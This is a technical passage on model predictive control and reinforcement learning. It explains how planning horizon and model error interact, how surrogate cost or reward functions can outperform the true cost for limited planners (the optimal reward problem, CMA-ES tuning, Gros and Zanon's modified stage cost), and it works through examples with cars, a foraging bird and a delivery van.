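The third claim, that one repair serves many tasks, is only partly right. A better model, a faster computer or a planner that branches on what other drivers do will help with any cost function, but a value function is specific to one cost function. If the designer changes the cost of a lane change to 4, the old $V$ is wrong and has to be computed or learned again, which took millions of simulated steps in the truck experiment. Within a single task, though, the same $V$ covers every initial state and, because it does not depend on $K$, every planning horizon.

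### When the model is wrong

All of this assumed an exact model. In the crosswind example, the model left out the wind, and the car settled at a cost of 5 per step. If the designer uses the windless model's value function, $0.618x^2$, as the terminal cost, the planner corrects by $u=-0.618x$, and the real car settles at $x = 1.62$, at a cost of 3.62 per step. By the argument above, this cost is the same for every horizon, including an unlimited one. The best possible cost is 1. To reach it with the true stage cost, the designer has to add the wind to the model and recompute the value function.

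A longer plan did no harm in that example, but it can. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) derives a bound that allows for an inexact model and an imperfect search as well as an error in the terminal value. In the form that *TD-M(PC)²* gives, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^K}\Big[\,\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon_m,K,\gamma) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_p + \gamma^K\varepsilon\Big].$$

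Here $\varepsilon_p$ is the loss from imperfect search, $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error on a single step, and $\mathcal{C}$ adds up the effects of that error along the plan. Dividing by $1-\gamma^K$ instead of $1-\gamma$ fits a planner that carries out all $K$ steps before it replans. As $K$ grows, the terminal error fades, but the planner relies more on predictions made from other predictions. The best horizon can therefore be an intermediate one.

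Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues gave the standard account of this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). They credit Petrik and Scherrer (2009) with first showing that a short horizon can reduce the loss from an inexact model. Jiang and colleagues compared planning to fitting a curve. A planner that looks far ahead can arrive at almost any policy, depending on the details of its model, and if the model comes from a few observations, some of those details are due to chance. A planner that considers only the next reward can arrive at just one policy whatever the model predicts, provided no two actions tie. A shorter horizon therefore protects against overfitting, just as fitting a straight line through noisy points does.

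They controlled the horizon through the discount factor. The task's own factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ stays fixed, and the planner uses a smaller $\gamma$. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $n$ observations of each action in each state, the loss is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{L_\gamma}{2n}},$$

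where $L_\gamma$ is a logarithm that grows with the number of policies the planner could arrive at. The first term is the price of looking less far ahead, and the second is the price of trusting the model. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from 0 to $90R_{\max}$ and cuts the factor in front of the square root by a factor of 100. The largest total reward possible is only $100R_{\max}$, so the bound gives the direction of the trade-off and says little about its size.

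The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, estimated models from 5 to 50 short runs, and planned with each model. The task's discount factor was 0.99, but the planning factor with the lowest loss was on average well below that, and it rose with the amount of data. Similarly, with a planner that samples possible futures, an intermediate depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. A designer can also use the data to pick the factor, by planning with a model estimated from one part of the data and testing the policy on a model estimated from the rest. In their tests, this did nearly as well as the best fixed factor at each amount of data.

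It is debatable whether a smaller discount factor still counts as keeping the true cost. The stage cost is unchanged, but the planner minimises a different sum from the designer's because doing so gives better results on the designer's sum. This advantage disappears when the model is exact, and Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, look instead at which features of the rewards and dynamics limit the loss from a short horizon.

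Recent planners with learned models show the same trade-off on a larger scale. *HaM-World* (2026) introduces a neural network that predicts how simulated robots will move, together with a planner that looks six steps ahead and adds a learned terminal value. After training, the researchers changed only the horizon:

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return (horizon) | Return at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 |
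|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | −16.3% |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | −85.8% |

The model's predictions got worse the further ahead they went. On the Finger task, in which a robotic finger spins an object, the squared error was 1.4 after five steps and 11.6 after twenty. The search may also have contributed, because the planner tried the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, and a twenty-step plan has more than three times as many actions to get right as a six-step one. The experiment therefore shows that a longer horizon can hurt this planner's performance a great deal, but it doesn't separate the effects of prediction error and search.

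### Better predictions and worse plans

If model error is the problem, a more accurate model is the obvious repair over short horizons. *HaM-World* compared its model with an established competitor on the same 64 candidate plans in each of 600 situations. Its model had smaller prediction errors at this range and picked the best candidate 33% of the time, compared with 15% for the competitor.

Singh (2026), an independent researcher, got the opposite result over longer distances. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* reproduces LeWorldModel, which learns to predict compressed images and plans with those predictions. The task was to move a dot to a goal in an arena with two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three trained models on the same 50 episodes per setting. An error of 1 in the table corresponds to predicting that nothing will move.

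| One-step prediction error | Goal 25 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

Success rose with model accuracy for near goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best for distant ones. With 50 steps allowed, the other two models finished further from the goal on average than a dot moving at random, because they overshot.

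These differences are too large to be luck in the choice of episodes, but accuracy may not have caused them. The two accurate models took three past frames as input, while the inaccurate one took a single frame. Singh also trained each of his own models only once. He suggests that a more accurate model leads the planner to extreme actions, which a score based only on the final state does not penalize, but says he has not tested this.

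Each plan covered 25 steps, so the near goals lay about where the plan ended and the distant ones far beyond it. In the same situation, Alrasheed and colleagues saw a planner with perfect predictions fall to 41%. A model cannot make up for a terminal score that ranks final states wrongly, and a planner that follows such a score more precisely may do worse.

This interaction between faults is a problem for the whole approach. The bounds above add a separate term for each fault, so reducing any fault improves the bound, even if that fault was offsetting another. In the crosswind example, a deliberately wrong stage cost cancelled two other faults. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a term for errors in the stage cost, and that term grows with the horizon, so using a surrogate can only make the guarantee worse. But the guarantee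 is an upper bound on the loss and doesn't account for errors that cancel, so it is no evidence that a surrogate will do worse. Changing the stage cost can also sometimes achieve more than any terminal cost could.

A planner can keep the true cost and look ahead only as far as its model is reliable. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) estimates how quickly model errors build up around each state and shortens the horizon where they build up fast. In its experiments, this made learning markedly more efficient than with the methods it was compared against. Other researchers train the model to produce good decisions rather than accurate predictions.

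## The case for designing the cost to suit the planner

Engineers can repair a planner by keeping the stage cost and changing other parts of it. They can instead keep the planner and tune the cost function. To do this, they run the planner with each candidate cost function, add up the true cost of the rollouts, and keep the candidate with the lowest total. They don't need to know which of the planner's faults raise the true cost, because the total includes the effects of all of them.

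### The optimal reward problem

The idea began with the question of why animals also pursue food, water and novelty when natural selection favours those that reproduce. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) defined the optimal reward for a given agent as whichever reward, not necessarily fitness itself, leads to the highest expected fitness across the environments the agent might live in.

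In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, a learning agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tried, every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and rewards that made drinking too attractive left the agent too little time to eat. In a second simulation, food appeared in boxes only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward favoured opening boxes from the start, so the agent had already learned to open them by the time the food appeared.

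Sorg, Singh and Lewis put an engineer in the place of evolution. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, writes the engineer's task as

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_O(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big].$$

Here $G(R)$ is the agent pursuing reward $R$, $M$ is its environment, and $h$ is the resulting history of observations and actions. $U_O(h)$ is the true reward accumulated along that history, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the designer is willing to consider. The designer's task is to choose the reward that yields the most true reward when this agent pursues it in this environment.

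The best $R$ can reverse the designer's preferences. In an example from Sorg's thesis, an agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or carry a worm to a pond and eat a fish, worth 1. It learned by trial and error and needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward favoured worms and heavily penalised fish, because the agent would not have had time to benefit from fishing. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised eating worms, which the agent might otherwise do on its way to the pond. With the true reward plus the best constant, the agent switched to fishing only when its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps.

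### Which agents can gain

Let $J(R)$ be the expected true reward when the agent pursues $R$, and let $R^*$ be the reward in $\mathcal{R}$ that maximizes $J$. If the true reward $R_O$ is in $\mathcal{R}$, the agent does at least as well by pursuing $R^*$ as by pursuing $R_O$, since $J(R^*) \ge J(R_O)$ by the definition of $R^*$. This argument assumes nothing about the agent, so it holds even if the agent has faults that the designer has not noticed.

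However, the guarantee holds only on average. The truck surrogate still did worse than the true cost when the truck turned off after two steps. The guarantee also applies to the reward that is truly best, but a designer can only estimate $J$ from a limited number of runs, so a candidate may score highest by luck.

To separate the effect of the reward from that of the agent's other settings, such as its planning depth or learning rate, Sorg and colleagues define six kinds of agent:

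| | Settings the designer favours | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | A: conventional agent | B: best limited agent with the true reward | C: unlimited agent with the true reward |
| **Best reward in $\mathcal{R}$** | D: conventional agent with a redesigned reward | E: best limited agent of all | F: unlimited agent with a redesigned reward |

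Moving right or down gives the designer more options, so the expected true reward cannot fall. Therefore $A \le B \le C \le F$, $A \le D \le E \le F$ and $B \le E$.

C and F are equal because C is already the best possible policy, so no other reward can improve on it. (The 2010 paper states the equality as a conjecture about E and F, which seems to be a slip, since its reasoning concerns agents without limits and Sorg's thesis states the equality for the two unlimited agents.) The possible improvement from changing the reward therefore shrinks to zero as the limits loosen.

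Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments E is strictly better than B, which means that a different reward would help even after the designer had tuned everything else. They conclude that designers should often give limited agents goals that differ from the designers' own, and that the right goals depend on the agents' limits.

The ordering leaves open whether B is better than D, that is, whether tuning the agent helps more than redesigning its reward. In one relevant experiment, an agent learned to control Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a line, by dividing angles and speeds into bins. The true reward counted the steps taken. Rewarding the height of the tip helped at every resolution except the coarsest, and from many starting points it helped more than changing the number of bins.

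Most of the evidence compares A with D, because finding the best settings would have taken too much computing. Sorg argues in his thesis that this is enough in principle, since a designer with only one setting available is also limited. But the comparison doesn't show how much a well-tuned agent would still gain. The experiment on planning depth comes closer to showing this, because depth is the limit there and a designer would normally set it as high as the computer allowed.

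### A bird with a short look-ahead

This is the experiment with the bird in three corridors. The reward that the bird pursued had two adjustable weights:

$$R(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right).$$

The term $\phi_E(s)$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. The bonus is zero if that was one step ago, half of $\beta_c$ if it was two steps ago, and nine tenths of $\beta_c$ if it was ten. The planner holds these counts fixed while it compares plans. With $\beta_E = 1$ and $\beta_c = 0$, the formula gives the true reward, so the guarantee applies.

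Suppose the bird looks three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away. Every plan then earns 0 under the true reward. The planner chooses at random among tied actions, so the bird wanders and often turns back. The bonus breaks the ties in favour of actions the bird has not tried recently, so the bird searches the corridors systematically until the worm comes within range. The designer needs to know only that the bird cannot see far enough, not where the worms are.

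For each depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights using runs of 10,000 steps. They then tested that pair against the true reward for 200,000 steps, averaging over 200 trials. The gain peaked at intermediate depths and vanished at depth 0, where the planner ignores every reward, and at depths of 8 or more. In some cases the bird with the surrogate ate at least as many worms as a bird that used the true reward and looked two steps further ahead. With five possible actions, looking two steps further can mean comparing 25 times as many sequences.

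Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other limits and in other environments, which is plausible because the two ends of the pattern follow from the argument above. The height of the peak is less informative, because they chose a bonus that was likely to help in this kind of environment.

### A bird that cannot see the worm

In a second experiment, Sorg and colleagues removed the limit on planning depth and hid the worm. The bird now saw only its own location, whether it was hungry, and whether there was a worm in its square. It built its model as though these observations were the whole state.

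| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with the true reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Moving at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Planning with the best surrogate | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unlimited | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the true reward, planning was far worse than moving at random. The model's predictions reflected how often the bird had met a worm at the end of each corridor, but did not depend on where the bird had just looked. A worm actually stays in place until the bird eats it, and the next one always appears in a different corridor. So the bird tended to keep searching the same empty place.

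The best surrogate weighted eating at 0.147 and the bonus for neglected actions at 0.989. Sorg explains that the bonus has to encourage exploration and outweigh the model's false predictions that food is close. The model never learned to predict where the worm was, but the bird still ate about 65% as many worms as the unlimited agent.

The unlimited agent kept track of the places it had searched since its last meal. In a world this small, that memory would be easy to add, because recording which of the three ends the bird has searched multiplies the number of states by at most eight. With thirty hiding places, the factor would be about a billion, while the surrogate would still have two weights. The case for the surrogate is therefore stronger in larger worlds, provided that a bonus this simple still works there.

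### The same problem for a car

Jain and colleagues carried the problem over to MPC, where states and actions vary continuously. Let $C_\theta$ be the true cost, with weights $\theta$, and let $u_t^{\mathrm{MPC}}(\tilde\theta)$ be the action that the planner takes at step $t$ when it minimises the cost with weights $\tilde\theta$. The best surrogate weights are

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\tilde\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_0,\,\varphi}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C_\theta\big(x_t,\, u_t^{\mathrm{MPC}}(\tilde\theta)\big)\right],$$

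where $p_0$ is the distribution of initial states and $\varphi$ describes how another driver behaves. The formula contains one minimisation inside another: the planner minimises the candidate cost over $K$ steps, and the designer minimises the true cost of the rollouts over $T$.

The designer needs rollouts under the real dynamics $f$, or a good simulation of them, to search for the weights. This search can take place before the car goes on the road. Even if the designer has a good simulator, the planner may need a cruder model because it has to finish its calculations between one action and the next.

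The candidate costs in the driving experiments were weighted sums of features such as the squared difference from a target speed, penalties for hitting another car and for leaving the road, and distances from the lane centres. A surrogate used the same features as the true cost but with different weights. Since doubling every weight leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, Jain and colleagues scaled each set of weights to length 1.

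### Searching for the weights

The designer cannot usually calculate the expectation in the formula, so Jain and colleagues estimated it by running the planner from $n$ initial states and averaging the true cost. They searched with CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which needs only a score for each candidate. *Investigation of Algorithms for Highly Nonlinear Model Fitting on Big Datasets* (2017) describes it as the most widely used optimiser of its kind. In outline, and with the stages that Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, lists, the search for a cost function runs as follows:

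1. Draw a group of candidate weights $\tilde\theta_i = m + \sigma L z_i$. Here $m$ is the centre of the search, $\sigma$ the step size, $z_i$ a vector of independent normal random numbers, and $L$ a matrix that stretches the cloud of candidates in some directions more than others.
2. Run the planner with each candidate and record the true cost of the rollouts.
3. Keep the best candidates and move $m$ to their weighted average.
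4. Update the covariance matrix $LL^\top$, so that more of the next candidates lie along directions that have recently led to improvement.
5. Adjust $\sigma$ and return to the first step.

For the last step, *EvoGrad* (2025) gives the rule

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\lVert p_\sigma\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathcal{N}(0,I)\rVert} - 1\right)\right),$$

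where $p_\sigma$ is a running total of the recent moves of $m$, and $c_\sigma$ and $d_\sigma$ are constants. If successive moves point the same way, the total is longer than random moves would make it, and the steps grow. If the moves cancel out, the steps shrink.

Jain and colleagues ran CMA-ES with an initial step size of 0.05 and stopped after 85 candidate sets of weights. For comparison, they also drew 85 sets at random. CMA-ES lowered the true cost more than the random draws did in a lane-change scenario and a merging scenario, so basing new candidates on earlier results helped somewhat.

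A method that needs no derivatives suits this problem because a small change in the weights often leaves the rollout's cost unchanged. In the slow-truck example, the rollout costs 15 for any charge below 1.5 per step behind the truck and 3 for any charge above it. The slope is zero on both sides, so a gradient method that starts at the true charge of 1 would stay there. A sampling method that draws charges around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would draw about one in six above 1.5, and those would score far better than the rest.

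### Following the slope

In other cases the slope is informative. In the crosswind example, a surrogate with offset $c$ leads to a long-run cost of $(2-c)^2 + 1$ per step, whose slope is $-2(2-c)$. If a search starts from the true cost, $c = 0$, and repeatedly moves downhill by a quarter of the slope, the offset becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches the best value, 2.

A computer can find this slope without a formula for the long-run cost. It works out how a change in the weights alters the planner's first action, how that action alters the next state, how the new state alters the next action, and so on through the rollout. *Policy Optimization for Unknown Systems using Differentiable Model Predictive Control* (2025) presents a method of this type, from earlier work by Zuliani and colleagues. Each update is

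$$\theta_{k+1} = \Pi_\Theta\big[\theta_k - \alpha_k d_k\big],$$

where $d_k$ is a generalised slope of the rollout's cost, $\alpha_k$ is a step size, and $\Pi_\Theta$ moves the weights back into the permitted range. The cost includes a penalty for entering forbidden states. Constraints on the plan create kinks where no ordinary slope exists, so the proof of convergence needs some technical assumptions even when the dynamics are known exactly.

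Sorg and colleagues, in their companion paper on gradient ascent, avoid flat stretches by making the agent's choice random. The agent takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\tau Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the predicted total reward of the best plan that begins with $a$. In the truck example, with $\tau = 1$ and a charge of 1, the best plan that begins by staying has a cost of 2 and the best that begins by changing lane has a cost of 3, so the car changes lane with probability 27%. At a charge of 1.25, the probability is 38%. Small increases in the charge now lower the expected true cost, so the search can follow the gradient.

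The slope of $Q$ with respect to the weights also obeys a formula much like the Bellman equation. For a plan of depth $d$ it is

$$\nabla_\theta Q_d(s,a) = \nabla_\theta R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,\nabla_\theta Q_{d-1}(s',a'),$$

where $\hat P$ gives the model's probabilities for the next state and $a'$ is the best action there. The planner can therefore compute the slope in the same pass as the plan. After each action the algorithm updates a running record $z$ of what made recent actions more likely, and then changes the weights by an amount proportional to $z$ times the true reward just received. No separate search is necessary, because the weights improve while the agent works. Like other slope-following methods, it will typically end at a local optimum.

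Recent work has replaced the fixed weights with a neural network that sets them for each situation. In *TurboMPC* (2026), the network sets the cost weights for each stage of an 8-step plan and is trained by backpropagating gradients through the whole rollout. Its initial output reproduces the default cost, so training starts from there. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026) trains a similar network by reinforcement learning and explores by adding random variation to the planner's actions. Reiter and colleagues point out that treating the planner as part of the environment avoids the need for gradients through it. The learner's action is then a full set of planner parameters. This is simpler to compute, but there may be many more numbers to choose, and the learner has to find out by sampling which changes help.

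### When every test is expensive

If each score requires a real experiment, even 85 candidates may be too many. Bayesian optimisation tries to use fewer. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, and the model predicts the score of each untested candidate and how uncertain that prediction is. The designer then tests the candidate with the best prospect of improvement, either because its predicted score is good or because the prediction is very uncertain, adds the result to the data and fits the model again.

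Hirt, Suwanto and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Surrogate Modeling for Closed-Loop Learning of Neural-Network-Parameterized Model Predictive Control*, examined how well this method works with complicated cost functions. (The "surrogate" in the title is the statistical model, not the planner's cost.) Their simulated task was to balance a pole on a cart. The planner looked 10 steps ahead, and they scored the rollout over 80 steps with a fixed evaluation cost. The planner's own stage cost was a weighted sum of squares plus the output of a small neural network.

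With 66 adjustable numbers in the cost, every version of the method clearly beat random search. The standard statistical model, a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, was only marginally better than random search with 546 numbers and not visibly better with 1,116. A model based on infinitely wide neural networks still improved on random search with 1,116, though all methods did worse than with fewer numbers. Each result is an average of 21 runs on one simple system. Hirt and colleagues compared the search methods only with one another, not with a planner that minimised the evaluation cost, so the experiment doesn't show how much a surrogate gains.

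### The perfect surrogate

An obvious objection is that a perfect surrogate always exists, which would make it unremarkable that some surrogate beats the true cost. Jain and colleagues give an example. If $u_t^*$ is the best possible action at step $t$, the designer can use the surrogate

$$C'(x_t,u_t) = \lVert u_t^* - u_t \rVert^2 .$$

A planner that finds the minimum will then take the best actions, whatever its horizon. Sorg's version, for agents with a finite set of actions, gives a reward of 0 for the action the designer wants in each state and −1 for any other, so even a planner that looks one step ahead will choose the desired action every time.

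A bad model is no obstacle either. For any score $q(s,a)$ that ranks the actions as the designer wants, Sorg and colleagues set the reward to

$$R(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} q(s',a').$$

The subtracted term equals what a planner with unlimited look-ahead will add for the future, so the two cancel and the planner ranks the actions by $q$ no matter how wrong $\hat P$ is.

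Jain and colleagues reply that these surrogates require the designer to know the best actions in advance. A designer who knew them could have the car carry them out without a planner. The useful question is how much a simple family of costs can achieve when nobody knows the best actions. In the truck example, a single number was enough to cut the cost from 15 to 3, but not to reach the optimum when the truck's departure varied.

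In the foraging world, Sorg and colleagues compared giving the bird a full table of rewards, one for each of 135 combinations of state and action, with giving it four weights on features that included how recently it had visited a place. In this version, six steps of look-ahead were enough for optimal behaviour. With the table, the bird approached the best possible result at every depth. With four weights, it fell short at depths below 3, but at depths from 3 to 5, where the planner could work out the remaining details, it reached the best result sooner than with the table.

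When the bird's model left out the walls between the corridors, the table still led to the best result at every planning depth tested, but learning took more than ten times as long. Deeper planning made learning slower, and the bird that ignored the model learned fastest, so the reward table was specifying the behaviour with no help from the planner. A surrogate is more useful when the planner's model is good enough to turn a small correction into sensible actions in many situations.

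Designers can also compute good answers for some situations in advance and learn a cost from them. *VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) does this for autonomous racing. In simulation, a "teacher" controller planned over a long horizon with complete track data. A "student" controller with a short horizon received only imperfect camera data, and a neural network set the weights of its cost. Training reduced the squared distance between the student's planned trajectory and the teacher's. This distance resembles the one in the perfect surrogate, but it is used only in training, so the student does not need to be given the best actions during a race. On tracks outside the training set, the student came close to the teacher's lap times with over 90% less computation per step.

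## The case for letting the cost absorb the model's errors

Trial and error can find a surrogate cost that improves a planner without showing how good a surrogate could get. When the planner's fault is an inaccurate model, that limit is known from theory. In *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, Gros and Zanon (2019) proved that a planner with a wrong model can still choose the best action in every state, at any planning horizon, if it has the right stage and terminal costs. Engineers optimising industrial plants already used a similar idea, adjusting the cost function instead of the model when the model had the wrong structure.

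### The modified stage cost

Let $V^*(x)$ be the value function under the real dynamics. The *action-value function* $Q^*(x,u)$ is the expected total cost of taking action $u$ in state $x$ and acting optimally from then on:

$$Q^*(x,u) = C(x,u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(x')\big],$$

where $x'$ is the real next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The lowest value of $Q^*(x,u)$ over all actions is $V^*(x)$. The difference $A^*(x,u) = Q^*(x,u) - V^*(x)$ is the *advantage*. When the numbers are costs, it measures how much worse an action is than the best one, so it is zero for the best action and positive for the others.

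Now let $\hat x'$ be the next state that the planner's model predicts. Gros and Zanon's modified stage cost is

$$\hat C(x,u) = Q^*(x,u) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\hat x')\big].$$

Substituting the definition of $Q^*$ shows what it does:

$$\hat C(x,u) = C(x,u) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(x')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\hat x')\big]\Big).$$

The modified cost is the true cost plus a correction for the model's prediction error. The correction raises an action's cost if the action leads somewhere worse than the model predicts, and lowers it if the action leads somewhere better.

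Suppose a van near its depot can take one of two roads, and costs are not discounted. The side road costs 1, and the van's map shows it running straight to the depot. In reality it ends at a closed bridge, and reaching the depot from there costs another 10. The main road costs 4 and leads to the depot. The planner looks one step ahead and uses $V^*$ as its terminal cost.

| | Planner's total with true cost | Planner's total with modified cost | Real total |
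|---|---|---|---|
| Side road | 1 + 0 = 1 | 11 + 0 = 11 | 11 |
| Main road | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 |

The van takes the side road under the true cost, for a total of 11, and the main road under the modified cost, for a total of 4. The terminal cost is correct at every location, including the closed bridge, where it is 10. That doesn't help the planner using the true cost, because its map predicts that the van will be at the depot, where the terminal cost is correctly 0.

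### Why it works at any horizon

A planner that looks $K$ steps ahead with the modified cost assigns to a policy $\pi$ the total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^k\,\hat C(\hat x_k,u_k) + \gamma^K V^*(\hat x_K)\right], \qquad \hat x_0 = x,\quad u_k = \pi(\hat x_k).$$

Inserting the definition of $\hat C$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^k Q^*(\hat x_k,u_k) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma^{k} V^*(\hat x_{k}) \;+\; \gamma^K V^*(\hat x_K)\right].$$

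The last term of the second sum cancels the terminal cost. Each remaining $V^*(\hat x_k)$ pairs with the $Q^*$ of the same predicted state, and the difference between the two is the advantage. Only $Q^*$ at the starting state has no partner, so the total is

$$Q^*(x,u_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\gamma^k A^*(\hat x_k,u_k)\right].$$

The policy that is optimal for the real system minimises every term at once. It reduces the first term to $V^*(x)$ and every advantage to zero, the lowest value an advantage can take. The planner's minimum is therefore the true value, $V^*(x)$, and the first action of its best plan is optimal in reality. The model's errors affect only the predicted states $\hat x_k$, and it doesn't matter which states the model predicts, because the lowest advantage is zero in every state.

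In the proof, the planner can choose a policy for the later steps. A planner that chooses a fixed sequence of actions does equally well if its model is deterministic, even if the real system is random. $Q^*$ averages over the real outcomes and accounts for the controller's responses to them, so in the traffic-island example, the modified cost of straddling the line would already include the benefit of seeing which lane is free. Reiter and colleagues list later extensions of the theorem to planners without discounting, planners that branch over several scenarios, and planners that make yes-or-no decisions.

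The cancellation works only if the terms are finite, and designers often give forbidden states an infinite cost. Gros and Zanon therefore require

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\hat x_k)\big]\,\big| < \infty \quad\text{for every } k,$$

where $\hat x_k$ are the states that the model predicts under the best real policy. Suppose a car has to pass close to a barrier, and its model contains a wind towards the barrier that does not exist. The best steering is safe in reality, but the model predicts a crash. The formula would then subtract infinity from a finite number. Gros and Zanon set the modified cost to infinity in such cases, so the planner rejects the best action. No stage cost can absorb this error, because the terminal cost of the predicted crash is infinite whatever the stage cost is.

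### An error in the terminal cost

The theorem also assumes that the terminal cost is exactly $V^*$. An example from Gros and Zanon's paper shows how much can depend on this. The real system is $x' = x + u$, the true cost is $x^2 + 2u^2$, and there is no discounting. The best action is $u = -x/2$, and $V^*(x) = 2x^2$. The model wrongly has the state doubling by itself, $\hat x' = 2x + u$. The formula then gives

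$$\hat C(x,u) = -5x^2 - 4xu + 2u^2 .$$

With the terminal cost $2x^2$, the planner chooses $u = -x/2$ at every horizon. Without a terminal cost, a one-step planner chooses $u = x$, which doubles the real state at every step, and a two-step planner has no best plan because larger actions keep lowering its total cost.

A terminal cost of $2.1x^2$, which is 5% too high, barely harms a one-step plan. The true cost of the rollout is about $2.01x^2$, compared with the optimum of $2x^2$. With a ten-step plan, the true cost rises to about $5.0x^2$. The model predicts that the state will grow by half at every step under the best policy, so each extra step of planning magnifies the error in the terminal cost. Gros and Zanon therefore say that it is highly desirable for the model to be stable under the best policy, although the theorem does not require it.

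The example's stage cost also looks odd. It is $-5x^2$ when the planner does nothing, so the planner seems to gain from being far from the target. The usual stability proofs need a stage cost that is positive away from the target. Gros and Zanon show that adding $\lambda(x) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\hat x')]$ to the stage cost, with a suitable function $\lambda$ and a matching change to the terminal cost, changes no decisions. This can make the stage cost positive if the best policy for the real system also stabilises the model. In this example that policy does not stabilise the model, so the method cannot be used. Even where the method works, it proves stability only for the model, and Gros and Zanon left stability of the real system to future work.

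### What the theorem does not provide

If the model is exact, the two expectations in the correction are equal, so $\hat C = C$ and the theorem gives no reason to change the stage cost. It therefore doesn't explain the surrogate in the slow-truck example, where the planner had an exact model but no terminal cost. In the crosswind example, the correction would account for the missing wind, but the terminal cost would still have to address the myopia.

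A bigger difficulty is that the formula contains the solution, $Q^*$, so this is the perfect surrogate again. With signs reversed, $\hat C$ is the reward that Sorg and colleagues constructed to cancel a bad model's predictions under unlimited look-ahead. The terminal cost $V^*$ extends their construction to short plans.

Gros and Zanon acknowledge that computing $\hat C$ requires knowledge of the real dynamics, and that in most non-trivial cases no setting of a practical cost function's weights will reproduce $\hat C$ exactly. But the theorem does establish that a wrong model need not limit performance, because tuning a flexible enough cost function can still produce the best policy.

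### Learning the cost from data

Gros and Zanon's proposal is to learn the cost by reinforcement learning. The planner has adjustable weights $\theta$ in its cost function. Let $V_\theta(x)$ be the total cost of its best plan from state $x$, and $Q_\theta(x,u)$ the total cost of its best plan that begins with action $u$. After each real step, from $x$ to $x'$, a method called Q-learning computes

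$$\delta = C(x,u) + \gamma V_\theta(x') - Q_\theta(x,u)$$

and updates the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(x,u),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The number $\delta$ compares what the planner expected to pay in total with the cost it has just paid plus what it expects to pay from the state it has actually reached. If things have turned out worse than expected, $\delta$ is positive, and the update raises the estimate for that action. The slope $\nabla_\theta Q_\theta$ is again a by-product of planning.

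Suppose the van's planner has a correct terminal cost and one weight, $\theta$, the charge for the side road, which starts at the true cost of 1. Each trip down the side road gives $\delta = 1 + 10 - \theta$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the charge rises from 1 to 2, 2.9, 3.71 and 4.44. After four trips it exceeds 4, and the van switches to the main road. The charge never reaches the theoretical 11 because the van stops using the side road, but the two roads are now in the right order.

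The same process can go wrong in the other direction. If the bridge were open and the charge started at 6, the van would never try the side road and never learn that it costs only 1. The usual remedy is to take a random action occasionally.

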